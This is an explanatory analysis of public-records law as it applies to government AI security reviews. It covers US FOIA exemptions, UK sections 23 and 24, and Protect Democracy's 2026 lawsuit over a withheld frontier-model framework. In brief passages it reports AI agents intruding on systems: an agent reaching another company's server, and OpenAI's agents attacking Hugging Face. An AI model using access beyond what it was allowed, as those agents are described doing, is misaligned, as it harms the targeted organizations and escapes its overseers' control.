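The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as descriptions of a vulnerability or an attack technique, and "defensive measures" against them. Agencies must withhold both from the public. In part (F) of the sample file, the explanation of how the agent reached another company's server could well be an indicator, but the date and the three-hour response probably are not.

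### The UK exemptions

Section 23 of the UK act exempts information that a listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to such a body. The list includes MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre advises on computer security. This class exemption is also absolute. AISI is not on the list, so its reports are not automatically exempt, but any paragraph in them that repeats the Centre's advice on a model's hacking ability would be.

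Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is "required" to safeguard national security, and the public interest test then applies. In a 2007 case, Norman Baker, a member of Parliament, had asked about the tapping of MPs' telephones, and the Cabinet Office would neither confirm nor deny holding any information. The tribunal upheld the refusal. It read "required" as reasonably necessary and said an authority does not have to point to a direct or immediate threat.

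The tribunal drew on a 2001 House of Lords deportation case, in which the judges said courts should give great weight to ministers' assessments of security risks. The Lords also accepted that cooperation with other countries can serve British security. AISI could use that point to withhold results CAISI had shared with it, though it would have to explain how releasing them would affect the relationship.

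A minister can also certify that information falls under either section. The requester can appeal to a tribunal, but for a section 24 certificate the tribunal considers only whether the minister had reasonable grounds.

In 2021 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, ruled that departments could cite the two sections as alternatives without saying which one applies, because naming section 23 would reveal that a security body was involved. A requester who asks whether GCHQ helped test a model may therefore not know whether the refusal rests on an exemption with a public interest test.

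### Earlier requests for AI records

EPIC had more success in 2019 against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body Congress had created to advise it. A federal judge in Washington rejected the commission's claim that FOIA did not cover it. The ruling entitled EPIC to have its request processed, but the commission could still claim exemptions.

The closest earlier counterpart to CAISI's files is the set of reports that section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order on AI required developers to give the Commerce Department. The reports were to cover the training of very large models, the protection of their weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that did not remove any reports already in the department's files.

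The Defense Production Act, on which section 4.2 relied, has a secrecy rule that may apply to these records. If a company asks for information it supplied under the relevant section of the Act to be kept confidential, the government may not disclose it unless the president decides that secrecy is contrary to the national defense. The rule would probably count as an Exemption 3 statute, in which case a requester could not argue that an old test result had become harmless.

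### The review framework and the request

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), section 3 required officials to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also required them to agree with developers on a voluntary framework giving the government, and then selected "trusted partners", access to these models before general release. The order does not specify whether the framework is secret.

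The government was already influencing releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended two models worldwide. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, was at first restored only for unnamed trusted partners. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

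On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official declined to describe it and said the fact that it was unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration had shown it to companies that attended a White House meeting, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Four days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) listed six categories of record. Protect Democracy wanted the terms, the companies involved and the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

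It also asked for faster processing, which FOIA allows when a requester whose main business is informing the public shows an urgent need. ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The others had produced nothing by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued in the federal court in Washington.

The group gave three reasons for urgency. The 2015 Act was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks, so information about each review would soon be out of date. And OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether the government's review tested for such attacks. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the judge to order a search by 15 September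 and, by the end of that month, either the records or a justification for withholding them.

The two sides then negotiated. According to Bot Mutiny, a joint report to the court on 15 September narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, records setting out GOLD EAGLE's terms that were given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. The group no longer asked for a list of the developers taking part, but it did ask who got early access to their models.

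### The refusal

On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, ONCD answered for all four bodies. The government withheld 30 records in full, totalling 60 pages. It supplied an index of each document's date, type and claimed exemptions, as agencies usually must in a FOIA lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

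| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no document described as GOLD EAGLE's terms. Either the government holds no such document or it did not find one, and the group could ask the court to examine the government's search.

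The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework afterwards. The 2009 order allows classification after an access request, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official, so the government would need to show that a senior official had directed it. The refusal letter says that release "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which doesn't exactly match any of the order's three levels.

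Companies have seen the framework, but this does not defeat the exemption claim, because the D.C. Circuit treats information as already disclosed only if an official has made the same information public. The companies' access does make the predicted damage less plausible, particularly if people without clearances have read the document.

The government also has a reasonable argument for secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported the White House's position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. If the seven pages describe what the classified tests look for, a hostile state could learn from them which abilities the government can detect. Protect Democracy says it does not want the benchmarks or thresholds. A court could order the government to remove those passages and release the procedure.

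The government relies on the 2015 Act for Exemption 3. Based on the Act's wording, this looks like its weakest argument for withholding the framework, because the Act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the government, and officials wrote the framework themselves. The argument would be stronger for a passage that repeated a vulnerability a company had reported.

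Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could withhold in a lawsuit, for example because they record deliberations, legal advice or communications with the president. The draft order fits this exemption well, because courts rarely order the release of drafts and this one includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises on whether government actions are lawful. But the government cites the draft as its record of the legal authority for both programs, so if the exemption claim succeeds, the public will still not know what that authority is.

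The exemption fits the finished framework much less well. Deliberative protection generally ends when an agency adopts a policy, and the Supreme Court has refused to treat documents as internal when they were exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, so the government may rely more on it. In 2013, however, a Washington judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely beyond the president's advisers. Protect Democracy could make the same argument about a framework that went to AI companies.

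### Why the partners' names count as customer information

The government says it applied Exemption 4 to the 28 messages because it derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. The reasoning seems to be that a developer told the office who its customers were, officials cleared some of them for early access, and the developer then received a message naming them, so anyone reading the message would learn part of the customer list.

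A customer list is much more clearly commercial than most safety findings, because it shows who buys and sells. Rivals could use it to approach the same firms. *Flyers Rights*, the Boeing case, supports redacting the parts of a government document that would reveal information a company supplied.

Protect Democracy's best answer is that the government decided which partners to clear. The names show which organizations officials allowed to use a powerful model before everyone else, and outsiders cannot check for favoritism without them. That is a good policy argument, but the court cannot weigh it under Exemption 4. The group may do better by challenging particular names. Some partners may have announced their access themselves, and the developer could hardly claim that those names were private. If officials added an organization that was not on any developer's list, its name did not come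 from a customer list.

The claim that no part of 46 pages can be released is also open to doubt. With the names removed, the messages might still show the conditions for early access or how many partners each model had, unless those details are classified.

There may also be a security reason to withhold the names, since a list of organizations with early access to a model that is good at hacking would interest anyone who wanted to steal the model. That argument belongs under Exemption 1. If the court accepts it for all 28 messages, the court need not consider the customer lists.

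### If the 2015 Act expires

The Act originally ran for ten years and has since depended on short extensions. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, according to the complaint, although Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse. On 2 September, the day after Protect Democracy sued, a stopgap funding law took effect and extended the Act to 11 December 2026, replacing the deadline the group had cited (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026; Legal 500, *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline*, 2026).

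A longer renewal has been harder to pass. The House's annual defense bill would extend the Act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep the extension. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step toward a package that would fund the government and might include the defense bill. The text was not yet public, Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*.

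Expiry would make little difference to documents the government already has. Under the Act's sunset clause, its provisions continue to apply to information obtained under it before the end date. All 30 records in the lawsuit date from before 30 September 2026, when the Act was in force, so the government could keep citing it whether or not Congress renews it. A developer that reported a vulnerability after a lapse would have to rely on Exemption 4 or classification unless Congress renewed the Act retroactively.

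### What the lawsuit can decide

No ruling on the refusal had been reported by early December 2026. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter shared first with Semafor.

If the judge does rule on each exemption, the decision could show AI developers whether the 2015 Act covers anything beyond technical details of threats, whether officials can withhold the terms of a voluntary program after sharing them with the companies in it, and how much of a government document officials may redact because it draws on a developer's information. The second point could matter to anyone who requests CAISI's testing agreements, which are also voluntary terms shared with companies. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the court could uphold Exemption 1 for the framework and the messages, and Exemption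 5 for the draft order, without ruling on the rest.

The lawsuit cannot settle whether a developer's test scores or CAISI's findings are exempt, because Protect Democracy did not ask for evaluation reports or incident notifications. The Commerce Department is in the case only through its export-control bureau, and NIST, which holds CAISI's reports, is not a defendant. Hickok argues that the June order leaves the public no way to get the benchmarks or the results through access requests. That is probably right for the classified benchmarks, but unclassified results remain subject to FOIA like any other agency record.
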